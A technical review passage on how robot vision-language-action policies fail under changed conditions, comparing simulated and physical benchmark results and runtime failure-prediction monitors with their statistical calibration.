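*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA under 17 disturbances on LIBERO. It reports that actions, the commands that leave the network, are the most fragile part of the system and that π0 is the most robust model. The study corrupted these commands on their way to the simulated motors to imitate wear, bad calibration and sudden jolts. Noise equal to 2.5% of the allowed range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% cut it to zero. Averaging the paper's results for π0 gives success rates of 44% under action disturbances, 63% with degraded images, 75% with changes in the environment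 and 81% with altered instructions. The paper attributes the weakness under action disturbances to compounding error.

Chen and colleagues reached a different ranking in November 2026, using 22 disturbances, three levels of severity and 93,800 rollouts. On average, models kept 74% of their normal success rate under changes to the environment, 61% under action disturbances, 56% with altered instructions and 55% with degraded images. Errors in the robot's information about its own position reduced success the most, to 54% of the normal rate.

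We can't tell from the two rankings which part is weakest, because there is no common scale for comparing amounts of blur and motor noise. The effect of motion blur, for example, depends on its strength. π0 succeeded 93.7% of the time with the blur that Guo and colleagues used. In Chen and colleagues' trials, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success under mild blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. The two studies also tested different action disturbances. Chen and colleagues did not include a constant bias, which was the worst one for π0, but they did include delayed and dropped commands.

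Individual results are more useful than the rankings. Blocking part of the camera's view was the most damaging disturbance in LIBERO-MOR, reducing success to 33% of its normal rate on average. In a home or a shop, a person leaning over the table would block the view in the same way. Delaying commands reduced success to 48% of normal, and every model performed better with dropped commands than with late ones. This suggests a risk for systems that execute a chunk of actions computed from old images, though a policy trained with simulated delays, like π0.7, may well be more stable.

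π0 is robust to degraded images but fragile to changes in geometry. The claim that it is the most robust model seems to clash with its collapse in LIBERO-Plus, but the studies mostly agree where they overlap. Guo and colleagues compared π0 with only two other models, and none of their 17 disturbances moved the camera in the scene or changed the starting pose. Without those two columns of the LIBERO-Plus table, π0 beats OpenVLA on every remaining column and beats π0-FAST on light, background and image noise. π0 and π0-FAST are level on layout, and π0-FAST is slightly ahead on instructions.

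### Harder tests and the best scores of late 2026

Some newer benchmarks combine changes cumulatively. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained five models on new demonstrations and tested them at five levels of difficulty, each keeping the changes from the level before. Objects move slightly at level 1 and further at level 2. Level 3 rearranges the scene, for instance by swapping the target with another object. Level 4 adds unfamiliar and lookalike objects, and level 5 rewords the instruction. π0.5 did best at every level, with success rates of 65.2%, 53.2%, 36.0%, 24.1% and 18.0%. The other four models had success rates between 4% and 10% at level 5.

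Rewording lowered scores by only about 3 points on average, but most attempts were already failing by then, so scores had little room to fall. The figure isn't comparable with the 25-point drop in LIBERO-Plus. Time limits also affect the scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues allowed 1.1 times the average human time. Success rose when they allowed more, levelling off at about 1.3 times, so some of the recorded failures were attempts that only needed more time.

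*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, which tests new combinations of familiar elements. π0.5 again did best, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new combinations of tasks.

Models have improved substantially on LIBERO-Plus. The best unmodified model in the original 2025 comparison on the full benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6%. In October 2026, *E0.5* (2026) reported 88.8%, or 8,905 of the 10,030 tasks, without any training on LIBERO-Plus. E0.5 is a world-action model, which also learns to predict how the scene will change. It is still relatively weak in the two conditions that caused models great difficulty in 2025, but it scored 84.4% with a moved camera and 83.7% with a changed starting pose.

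Other recent models are more uneven:

- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% with a changed starting pose but 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. Its stated total of 87.8% is puzzling, since these and its other category scores would give at most about 83% with the benchmark's usual mix of tasks.
- A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 80.0% overall, with 65.7% for the camera and 60.8% for the starting pose.
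- GR00T-N1.7, from Nvidia, scored 97.9% on ordinary LIBERO in Wang, Rao and colleagues' trials but 38.4% with a changed starting pose.

Some models now cope with a bumped camera, but a buyer still can't infer from a high LIBERO score that a particular model will.

Progress on LIBERO-PRO's two hardest changes looks much slower. As of April 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Robotic Manipulation on LIBERO-Pro (test)* lists best results of 24.3% for moved objects and 31.5% for different tasks. These figures are secondhand, and models from later in the year may do better.

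### What more varied training repairs

Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories, made by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the successful replays. The retraining helped mainly with conditions that the new data varied. The data included other camera positions, and success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. It included no other starting poses, and success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Total success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Replay could hardly have supplied other starting poses, because a recorded movement generally works only from the pose where it began.

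Even that repair may not carry over to other tests. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran LIBERO-X on an OpenVLA-OFT trained with the LIBERO-Plus data, it scored 0.9% at the easiest level. The same model trained on their own 2,520 demonstrations scored 29.0%. They conclude that variety in the movements matters more than the number of demonstrations. This is plausible, since the replayed data repeat the same movements. However, the easiest level closely resembles their own training scenes, so the comparison would favour their data even if variety made no difference.

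Guo and colleagues tried a more targeted method. During training, they searched for the small errors in actions that the network handled worst, and trained it on those. They also trained it to give the same actions when an image or instruction changed in ways that didn't affect the task, concentrating on the most harmful changes. π0's average success rate under the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. With dead pixels in the image, its success rate rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. With an external force pushing on the robot, which was not part of the training, the rate rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. Adding disturbances at random made the average slightly worse, and cut success under misleading instructions from 79.2% to 56.7%.

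They repeated part of the experiment on a physical Fairino FR5 arm with four simple tasks, such as putting bread on a plate. On one task, π0's success rate under disturbance was 37.5% after 25 demonstrations, 60.0% after 50 and 65.0% after 100. Their method reached 92.5% after 25 demonstrations. They left external forces out of these trials because the forces could have damaged the robot.

None of these datasets was designed to teach recovery. Fei and colleagues discarded failed replays, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues discarded demonstrations with pauses or detours. The theory of compounding error suggests that examples of correcting mistakes would be especially valuable, but these experiments can't show how much such examples would add.

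### What a success rate leaves out

Changing one condition at a time helps identify why a policy fails, for example whether it fails in a new kitchen because of the camera angle or the wallpaper. The design's main weakness for safety is that, like most tests of learned policies, it measures only task success. Fei and colleagues illustrate one failure in which an arm did not turn far enough and hit another object, but the score does not distinguish this from a harmless miss.

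In the simulator, grasping at a missing bottle is an ordinary task failure. If someone had just taken the bottle and still had a hand there, the same movement could close the gripper on their fingers. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and LIBERO's scenes contain no people.

Researchers could fix much of this by reporting collisions and contact forces alongside success, which would take little extra work because a simulator already computes every contact, speed and distance. SafeLIBERO, another extension of the benchmark, adds obstacles for safety studies. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses LIBERO-PRO to test a runtime monitor, but a monitor that can predict task failure can't necessarily predict when someone is about to get hurt.

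The choice of models also limits the results. Nearly all are openly available and fine-tuned on a narrow set of simulated demonstrations. The LIBERO-X training set has about four per task. A commercial policy trained on thousands of hours of data from many homes will have seen many camera angles and starting poses, so its performance would probably drop less when either changes. Its developers may not have published a test that shows this. Each model would still need its own test, because models with almost identical LIBERO scores performed very differently when conditions changed.

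## Trials on physical robots

Simulators only approximate how objects slip, bend and collide, and they leave out many faults of real cameras, motors and networks. Physical trials include the real physics and these faults, but they are slow, so most results come from a few dozen attempts. The trials in this section used laboratory robot arms run by learned policies, unless the text says they were simulated.

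### What real contact adds

Simulated contact forces can help to compare policies, but they are a poor guide to how hard a robot would hit someone. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a simulated benchmark that scores safety separately from success, acknowledges that its simulator computes contact only once per time step. This smooths out brief impacts, so the recorded peaks are partly artefacts of the software. *PAC-ACT* (2026) reports a peak that looks far too high, 8,452 newtons (the weight of about 860 kilograms), when a policy pushed an arm into a table from an unfamiliar state, apparently in simulation.

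In *CaPtain* (2026), a program estimated the force at the wrist of a physical arm and stopped the arm when it touched something. Over 85 such stops, the median peak force was 5.9 newtons, roughly the weight of a 600-gram object. This figure covers only the contacts that the program caught, so it doesn't show how hard the arm would press without the program.

*Models Matter* (2026) counted the objects that robots destroyed while learning contact tasks by trial and error. With the largest force commands, two standard learning algorithms destroyed 26 and 31 objects. A design based on impedance control, which makes the arm yield like a spring when it meets resistance, caused no damage beyond normal wear. A trained policy would probably break fewer objects than one still learning, but a yielding controller should limit the force in both cases.

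The experimenters skipped an even higher force level because it exceeded their safety threshold, much as Guo and colleagues had skipped external pushes. These decisions were sensible, but they mean physical trials tend to leave out the most dangerous conditions.

Laboratories also often hold constant the conditions that would test a robot's sensing. Spa-Bench, one of the larger physical benchmarks of 2026, ran entirely in a windowless room with fixed lights and cameras. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists lost sensor information among the reasons active safety systems fail, along with wrong predictions of human movement and delayed feedback.

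### How much 30 attempts can show

Someone has to watch each attempt by a physical robot and then put the objects back. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) compared 12 trained policies on three tasks in two conditions, with 30 attempts for each combination of policy, task and condition. That makes 2,160 attempts of up to 40 seconds each, or up to 24 hours of robot motion, not counting the time to reset the table. There were more than 40 times as many simulated LIBERO-MOR trials.

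One of the 12 policies managed to insert a plug into a socket in 10 of 30 attempts. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 successes in 30 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 19.2% to 51.2%, so the policy's true success rate could plausibly be one in five or one in two. With 100 successes in 300 trials, the interval would shrink to between 28% and 39%.

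Small samples are even less informative about rare events. If no hazardous failure occurs in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such failures is about 3/n. Thirty harmless attempts therefore can't rule out a hazardous failure rate of one in ten. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a hazardous failure.

Evaluators also have to count hazardous cases separately. In the physical trials of *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), each attempt ended in success, a timeout or a safety stop, but timeouts and safety stops both count as failures in the success rates.

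### The right steps with the wrong distance

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied "frozen" VLAs, which are not retrained for new conditions. They observed that after the camera position or table height changes, a VLA often still approaches, grasps and carries in the right order but gets a distance or force wrong, for example by grasping a few centimetres too shallow or pushing too weakly.

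Kwon and colleagues ran physical trials of π0.5 on an xArm7. The policy had scored 95% on pick-and-place in the workspace where it was fine-tuned. After they moved the robot's base, it succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and in 2 of 30 with a new object; every failure was a missed grasp.

They then corrected the robot with written instructions. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a correction such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and a program adds the resulting offset to the policy's commands during that window. The policy performs the rest of the task unaided. With these corrections, success rose to 30 out of 30 in both familiar-object conditions and to 24 out of 30 with the new object. Two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, stayed at 0 out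 of 30, because the policy never got past the first step and no offset could supply the missing steps.

The improvement is large, but "one sentence" means one sentence per failing run, and each condition consisted of three runs of ten attempts. In each familiar-object condition without correction, the policy succeeded nine or ten times in the one run where the object was still within the range covered by fine-tuning, and at most twice in each of the others. The Wilson interval is valid only if the 30 attempts are independent, but they are closer to three situations repeated ten times each, so a fourth situation could have produced almost any score.

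The offset also does not adjust to the scene. In simulation, Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction on all 50 attempts at a microwave task. It turned 5 of the 9 failures into successes but made 8 of the 41 successful attempts fail. On a physical robot, an offset that pushes the gripper further down would do so whether a cup or a hand was underneath.

Wrong distances are only one kind of failure, and probably not the most common when the instruction is new. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on unfamiliar instructions in simulation, with one person labelling 133 combinations of model and instruction. The percentages are for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 respectively:

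- Task misunderstanding (47% and 50%): the policy misreads a description such as "the middle bowl" and goes to the wrong one.
- Perception failure (25% and 22%): the instruction names the object directly, but the policy picks another.
- Execution misalignment (23% and 22%): the target is right, but the distance or force is wrong.
- Multi-step planning (5% and 7%): the policy completes the first step and abandons the second.

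The type of failure seems to depend on what has changed. A robot that has been moved tends to reach for the right object but miss it, while a robot given a new instruction tends to reach for the wrong one.

*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested whether policies can apply familiar spatial words to familiar objects in new pairings. For instance, a policy that had learned "upside-down" with a striped cup might have to choose the upside-down white cup. Three policies on a small SO-101 arm succeeded in 67.5% to 73.3% of attempts with trained pairings but only 40.7% to 52.0% with new ones. In matching scenes where the instruction required no spatial reasoning, they succeeded in 81.7% to 89.2% of attempts. The arm could usually make the movement, so the policies' difficulty with new pairings was mostly in interpreting the instruction.

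### Missed grasps and near misses

Policies also fail often without any deliberate change. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Nvidia's GR00T on 510 demonstrations of eight tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a mushroom on a plate. To collect data for a failure detector, they then ran the fine-tuned model 399 times on the same tasks with a Kinova arm, and it failed 254 times.

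Gemini, an AI model, labelled the failures from video. In 144 of them (56.7%), the robot never got a secure grip on the right object. It got stuck in 12.2%, misplaced the object in 11.4%, knocked over, pushed away or dropped something in 9.4%, and failed to open or close something in 7.5%. Only three failures involved the wrong object. Grasp failures became apparent an average of 4.7 seconds into the attempt.

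The failures were very different in the same study's simulated tests. On LIBERO-X, 37.0% of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object and 9.0% a failed grasp, so a designer who relied on the simulated figures would prepare for the wrong kind of failure. The difference doesn't prove that simulators make grasping too easy, because LIBERO-X deliberately rearranges the scene, while the policy had practised the physical tasks.

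A grasp can fail by very little. In the trials of *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, on a two-armed ALOHA robot, OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, then often missed by less than a centimetre. π0 did much better. Its average success rate fell only from 72.3% to 66.8% when the objects moved, and to 58.5% when they were also new. In LIBERO-PRO, moving the objects had reduced π0 to zero. The ALOHA demonstrations covered many object positions, which probably explains most of the difference. (The ALOHA figures are approximate, since some of the published rates, such as 87%, are impossible with exactly 50 attempts.)

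A robot's behaviour after a missed grasp matters more for safety than the miss itself. In a simulated example from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), the gripper misses a bowl and continues towards the plate empty. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), also based on simulation, describes robots that close the gripper on air and then get stuck, because the demonstrations almost never show a closed gripper reopening to retry. A simple rule that opened the gripper in such cases roughly doubled success on selected tasks. On a physical robot, the same rule would drop the load if it misclassified a good grasp as a failed one.

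Chen, Cao and Shou tested policies on a Franka arm with a new tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side, and objects in random positions. For π0.5 trained on 50 physical demonstrations, success fell from 67.8% in familiar conditions to 52.2% in the changed ones. Doubling the demonstrations raised success to 78.9% in familiar conditions but only to 54.4% in changed ones.

Chen, Cao and Shou report that most failures in the changed conditions were near misses, in which the robot almost completed the task but failed in the last phase. The plug reached the socket but sat a few millimetres off, or the broom touched the cube but pushed it past the dustpan. Changes in lighting also shifted the gripper sideways or in depth, so some grasps failed. The paper illustrates these physical failures but doesn't count them, and in its simulator failed grasps were the most common failure at the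 start of practice. Near misses may be typical mainly of tasks that end with a precise movement, such as inserting a plug with 3 millimetres of clearance.

The remedy was to let the policy practise in a simulated copy of the workspace and to penalise the phase in which each attempt failed. Success in changed conditions rose to 72.2% (95% interval 62.2% to 80.4%). For ordinary training on the same 50 physical demonstrations, the interval was 42.0% to 62.2%. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Some of the remaining failures occurred where the single camera could not resolve depth, and more practice in simulation is unlikely to fix that.

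### Trials in several laboratories

A single laboratory can test policies in only a few rooms. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread testing across seven universities with the same type of Franka arm. Evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes, then compared two policies without knowing which was which. They also scored the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 10,783 rollouts in the project's July 2026 data release.

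The policies coped well with different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. In the simulated trials, by contrast, moving the camera often made policies fail badly. The difference suggests that broad training data help. The policies had more trouble with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps.

The strongest policy in the pool, a version of π0-FAST, often froze after one failed attempt. It sometimes hovered with an object still in its gripper, and it overshot and hit cabinets or shelves. When an evaluator told it to "do absolutely nothing", it moved anyway. A language model compiled these observations from the evaluators' notes, with links to videos but no counts, so they show that the behaviours occur but not how often.

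RoboArena has enough rollouts to provide some evidence about rare events, but its evaluators scored progress and preference, not danger. If they had checked every rollout for hazardous failures and found none, the upper limit on the rate of such failures would be about 0.07% per rollout, or one in 1,400. That limit would apply only to policies that had passed a screening, in which a specially trained evaluator tries out each new policy before it joins the pool and is ready to intervene if it might damage the robot.

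RoboArena is also not a fully independent test. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine co-wrote both RoboArena and papers from Physical Intelligence, and the winning policy derives from that company's π0. However, the comparisons were blind, which leaves little room for favouritism in the scoring.

Developers' figures about their own robots need more caution. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in unfamiliar rooms, but the company chose the tasks and the scoring rules. A success rate or successes per hour doesn't show how often a person had to step in, or whether the reason was a stuck gripper or an arm heading for someone's face. Amazon's figure for FAR-1 counts deployed robots, not failures. A useful reliability figure would give interventions per hour of operation, with the reason for each, in rooms the developer did not choose. π0.5's success rate fell from 95% to a third of attempts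 after its base moved, so a good score in the original workspace may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

### Behaviours and when they become dangerous

The table lists behaviours from these trials. The causes are mostly inferred from the theory and from what the robots did, since few of the studies tested them directly. The last column is a judgement about what would turn each behaviour into a hazardous failure.

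| Behaviour | Likely cause | Documented instance | When it becomes hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | An unfamiliar state, or an instruction the policy can't interpret | Tien-Smith and colleagues: three policies failed all 150 attempts at new counting tasks, almost always without acting | The robot is holding something hot or heavy, or moves again once someone has reached in |
| Repeating a motion | Too little memory to register that a step is finished | Atreya and colleagues: a policy kept grabbing a cup that it had already put down | Someone reaches for the object between two attempts |
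| Wrong object | A misread instruction or a look-alike | Atreya and colleagues: a policy confused tape with a stapler | The object is sharp or hot, or someone is holding it |
| Missed grasp, then continued execution | No check that the grasp worked; few recoveries in the demonstrations | *LIBERO-RECOVER*, in simulation: an empty gripper travelled on towards the plate | A hand is where the object was, or the next step relies on a firm grip, such as cutting |
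| Excessive force | Large commands against a rigid surface, without a yielding controller | *Models Matter*: robots destroyed 26 and 31 objects while learning | Part of a person's body is between the gripper and the surface |
| Drift off task | Accumulated errors or a distracting object | Atreya and colleagues: a policy turned to plastic food halfway through closing a drawer | The arm enters a space that people expect to be clear |
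| Dropped load | A weak grip or an early release | Atreya and colleagues: a policy often dropped blocks from a height when stacking | The load is heavy, sharp, hot or breakable, and someone is below or beside it |

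## Tests of monitors that warn of failure during a task

Many failures of learned policies take several seconds to develop. In the physical GR00T trials, grasp failures became apparent almost five seconds into the attempt on average, which would leave a runtime monitor some time to raise an alarm. Researchers have tested such monitors mostly in simulation and sometimes on laboratory robots. A monitor computes a score at regular intervals, usually whenever the policy outputs a new action chunk, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in what they use to compute the score.

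### Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions

Policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the camera images looked unfamiliar would stop many robots that were doing fine. FIPER, the monitor introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), therefore combines novelty with uncertainty about the next movement. It needs only a few successful rollouts and no examples of failure.

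To measure novelty, FIPER feeds the policy's encoding of the observation into two small networks. One, g, has random weights that never change. The other, f, is trained to match g's output on the successful rollouts. The novelty score is the distance ‖f(O) − g(O)‖, where O is the current observation. The distance is small for observations like those in the successful rollouts and tends to be large elsewhere, because f was not trained to match g there.

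To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate a batch of action chunks from the same observation, each from different random numbers. For each future step, it sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins along each axis and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in a bin. Entropy is high when the positions are scattered widely and low when they form two tight clusters, as can happen when the policy has two equally good routes to choose from. Variance would be misleading because it is large in both cases.

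FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent chunks and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. It caught 91% of the failures, on average 30% of the way through the time limit, but also raised an alarm in 35% of the successful rollouts. When either score could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of the successful rollouts. The policies were small and each had learned a single task, so the figures may not apply to VLAs.

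### Plans that change or make no progress

Successive chunks often overlap. For example, the 25 movements that π0 discards from each chunk cover the same half second as the first half of the next chunk. A large difference between two chunks where they overlap suggests erratic behaviour.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, which combines a consistency check of this kind with a vision-language model. The check, called STAC, samples several chunks at each computation and measures the statistical distance between the old and new predictions for the overlapping steps. Like FIPER, it needs no failure data. A robot that hovers, or smoothly carries away the wrong object, may still produce consistent plans, so Sentinel uses the vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and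 raise alarms only after an error is visible.

They also tested STAC without the vision-language model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag, was 88% for pushing the chair. For sorting blocks it was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. STAC's score tends to rise when a policy chooses between several good routes, which happens often in sorting. STAC also adds up its scores over the whole rollout, and failed rollouts usually last longer, so it may detect failures late and mostly because the rollouts are long. The retest is weak evidence about Sentinel as a whole, because it left out half of the system.

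### Hidden states and emitted actions

SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers its network computes on the way from images to actions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small second network, or probe, turns the hidden state at each step into a risk score. The probe is trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. SAFE treats every step of a failed rollout as an example of failure, including the steps before anything went wrong.

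Podolinsky and colleagues changed these labels for VLA-TuG, the probe in their November 2026 study. They trained it on failed rollouts only up to the moment the failure became apparent, because later steps show the failure itself rather than what leads up to it. In LIBERO-X simulations, the other labelling schemes they tried lowered early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

Reading hidden states requires access to the inside of the model, which the makers of closed models don't give. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, used only the emitted actions. If a chunk has H actions of D numbers each and the robot executes s of them before the next chunk, their first signal is the mean squared difference over the overlap:

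(1 / ((H − s)D)) · Σ ‖old action − new action‖²

The second signal is the size of the whole chunk, √Σ‖a‖², since oversized corrections often precede a failure. A network with about 24,000 parameters combines both signals with elapsed time and a task description. Unlike STAC, ActProbe needs only one chunk per computation, but it needs failed rollouts for training.

Huang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one (guessing would give 0.5). On simulated tasks that the monitors had not been trained on, ActProbe's average AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for a version of SAFE. Failed rollouts tend to run until the time limit, so their first quarters may last longer than those of successful ones and give any monitor more chances to produce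 a high score.

Retests have given conflicting results on whether ActProbe or SAFE is better. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) found ActProbe barely ahead of the same version of SAFE after 60 actions, with both scores rounding to 0.81. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X trials, ActProbe did far worse than SAFE. Each new monitor tends to perform best in the paper that introduces it, so the ranking is unsettled.

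### Disagreement under small changes

Another approach is to change the policy's input slightly and measure how much its output changes. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, shifted the camera image at random by small amounts and measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied. In simulation with part of the view blocked, this measure was no better than guessing at recognising the steps just before a failure (AUROC 0.496).

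*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* presents PFD, a method that changes the network's weights instead of the image. PFD runs the original policy, which alone controls the robot, alongside four slightly altered copies. It gives all five the same random numbers and computes the variance of their actions. Training should constrain the network's behaviour more tightly in familiar situations than elsewhere, so small weight changes should have little effect in familiar ones. The extra copies add computing time, though two versions worked almost as well as five.

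Across the simulated LIBERO-PRO tests, PFD had an average AUROC of 0.87, against 0.81 for sampling several chunks from the unaltered policy. Both scored lowest when objects had moved in the LIBERO-Object suite, where PFD scored 0.64 and sampling 0.48. This fits the earlier concern that samples sharing a shortcut will agree. But sampling scored 0.94 when objects had moved in LIBERO-Spatial, so it can sometimes detect failures even when the policy has memorised positions.

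In the physical trials, a π0.5 policy trained with a green cup had to handle a black one. Across 30 successful and 20 failed runs, PFD's balanced accuracy was 82.5%. A novelty score adapted from FIPER scored higher, at 91%, perhaps because unfamiliarity predicts failure well when there is only one task and one change.

### Choosing the threshold

A method called conformal prediction can set the threshold from successful rollouts alone. Run the policy until it has succeeded n times, record the highest score in each of those rollouts, and sort these peak scores. If α is the tolerable rate of false alarms, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

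k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the n old ones, so that the order of all n + 1 is a matter of chance. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
2. The new peak score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking.
3. It causes a false alarm only if it lands above the k-th smallest old peak, which leaves n + 1 − k places. The probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).
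4. Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), that probability is at most α.

With n = 50 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest peak. The chance of a false alarm in a successful rollout is at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

Small samples can't support strict limits. With 14 successes, the highest possible threshold is the largest of the 14 peak scores, and a new success still has a 1 in 15 chance of exceeding it, so α can't be below about 0.067. An α of 0.05 would require the 15th smallest of 14 scores. In general, α must be at least 1/(n + 1) for n successes, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 successes and a 0.1% limit at least 999. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for calibrating each run on their physical arm. Römer and colleagues had ten per physical task, enough for a limit of about 9%, yet they averaged their results over nominal limits from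 1% to 10%.

Using peak scores is essential because a monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm in one rollout. Mahato and Ren instead set their threshold at the 95th percentile of individual step scores. Their best probe then issued 3.3 separate warnings per rollout in unchanged conditions, though some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 rollouts in those conditions. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated trials, 12.5% of successful rollouts scored above the threshold at the 60th action, but 50.7% had crossed it at least once by then.

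The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets one might have collected. With n = 50 and α = 0.1, about one set in nine gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds 15%. In Podolinsky and colleagues' trials on familiar tasks, conformal thresholds kept to their target in only 57% to 71% of runs, which is unsurprising given this variation.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. FIPER caught 91% of failures with a threshold that varies over time and carries no guarantee. Using a constant conformal threshold instead reduced false alarms from 35% to 13%, but also reduced the share of failures caught to 59%.

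To limit both kinds of error, Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn-then-Test. It accepts a threshold only if labelled successes and failures show, with 90% confidence, that false alarms stay below one limit and that the share of failures caught early stays above another. If the data are insufficient, it returns no threshold, which is more useful to a buyer than a threshold that doesn't meet its stated limits. With false-alarm limits between 15% and 50%, 4 to 7 of the 14 simulated runs produced no threshold. With a limit of 10%, fewer than half of the runs produced one, even when only one in ten failures had to be caught early.

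### What happens in new conditions

The conformal guarantee assumes that the next rollout comes from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. That assumption fails under distribution shift, which is when a monitor is most needed. In a new kitchen, for example, the monitor's scores may be higher even when the robot succeeds.

A monitor calibrated on familiar tasks can perform much worse on unfamiliar ones. When Podolinsky and colleagues set a conformal threshold for 20% false alarms, the actual rate was 19% on familiar simulated tasks and 37% on unfamiliar ones. The share of failures caught before they became apparent fell from 73% to 62%. More calibration on familiar tasks would not help, because it would only measure the familiar conditions more precisely.

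Rajaprakash and colleagues' remedy, SAFECAST, adds new rollouts to SAFE's training and calibration data. They produced these rollouts by running the policy again after putting distracting objects in the scene or rewording the instruction. The table compares their results with those of three other tests in changed conditions.

| Study | Test | Failures recognised | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
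| Rajaprakash and colleagues | π0 on a physical arm, with clutter, new objects and new tasks | F1 score of 0.54, against 0.41 for SAFE | Averaged over nine threshold settings | Scored by rollout, not by moment |
| Mahato and Ren | Simulated OpenVLA; probe fitted to blocked views, tested on shifted images | AUROC of 0.69, against 0.97 on blocked views | 3.3 warnings per rollout in unchanged conditions | Targets the last 15 steps before a logged failure |
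| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated OpenVLA on new tasks, with seven kinds of change | 71% at the 60th action; 84% if earlier alarms count | 13% at the 60th action; 51% if earlier alarms count | 60 actions into a maximum of 220 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Simulated GR00T on new tasks, false-alarm limit of 20% | 37% | 16% | Before the failure became apparent |

The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. SAFECAST raised it for all four combinations of policy and setting, but more than half of the physical π0 rollouts failed, so a program that called every rollout a failure would have scored 0.73. SAFECAST did beat that program with π0-FAST on the same arm, 0.81 to 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes outside those they prepared for.

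Mahato and Ren's probe may have scored 0.97 partly because it recognised familiar episodes, since the runs used to fit and test it began from identical starting states. Its drop to 0.69 under a different visual change is more informative. They also say someone would have to check the logged failure times by hand before the probe could count as giving useful warning.

VLA-Scope had an easier test in one respect, because its training data included all seven kinds of change used in the test, although Zhu and colleagues held out whole tasks. The monitor first classifies the opening image and instruction as familiar or changed, and computes a risk score only if they look changed. This first stage missed 216 of the 1,400 changed cases, and 45 of those 216 ended in failure without a risk score. It also runs only once, so a hand that enters the scene later can't trigger it. The monitor missed one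 failure at the 60th action, when the robot had behaved normally so far. The robot then barely moved from about the 68th action to the 180th.

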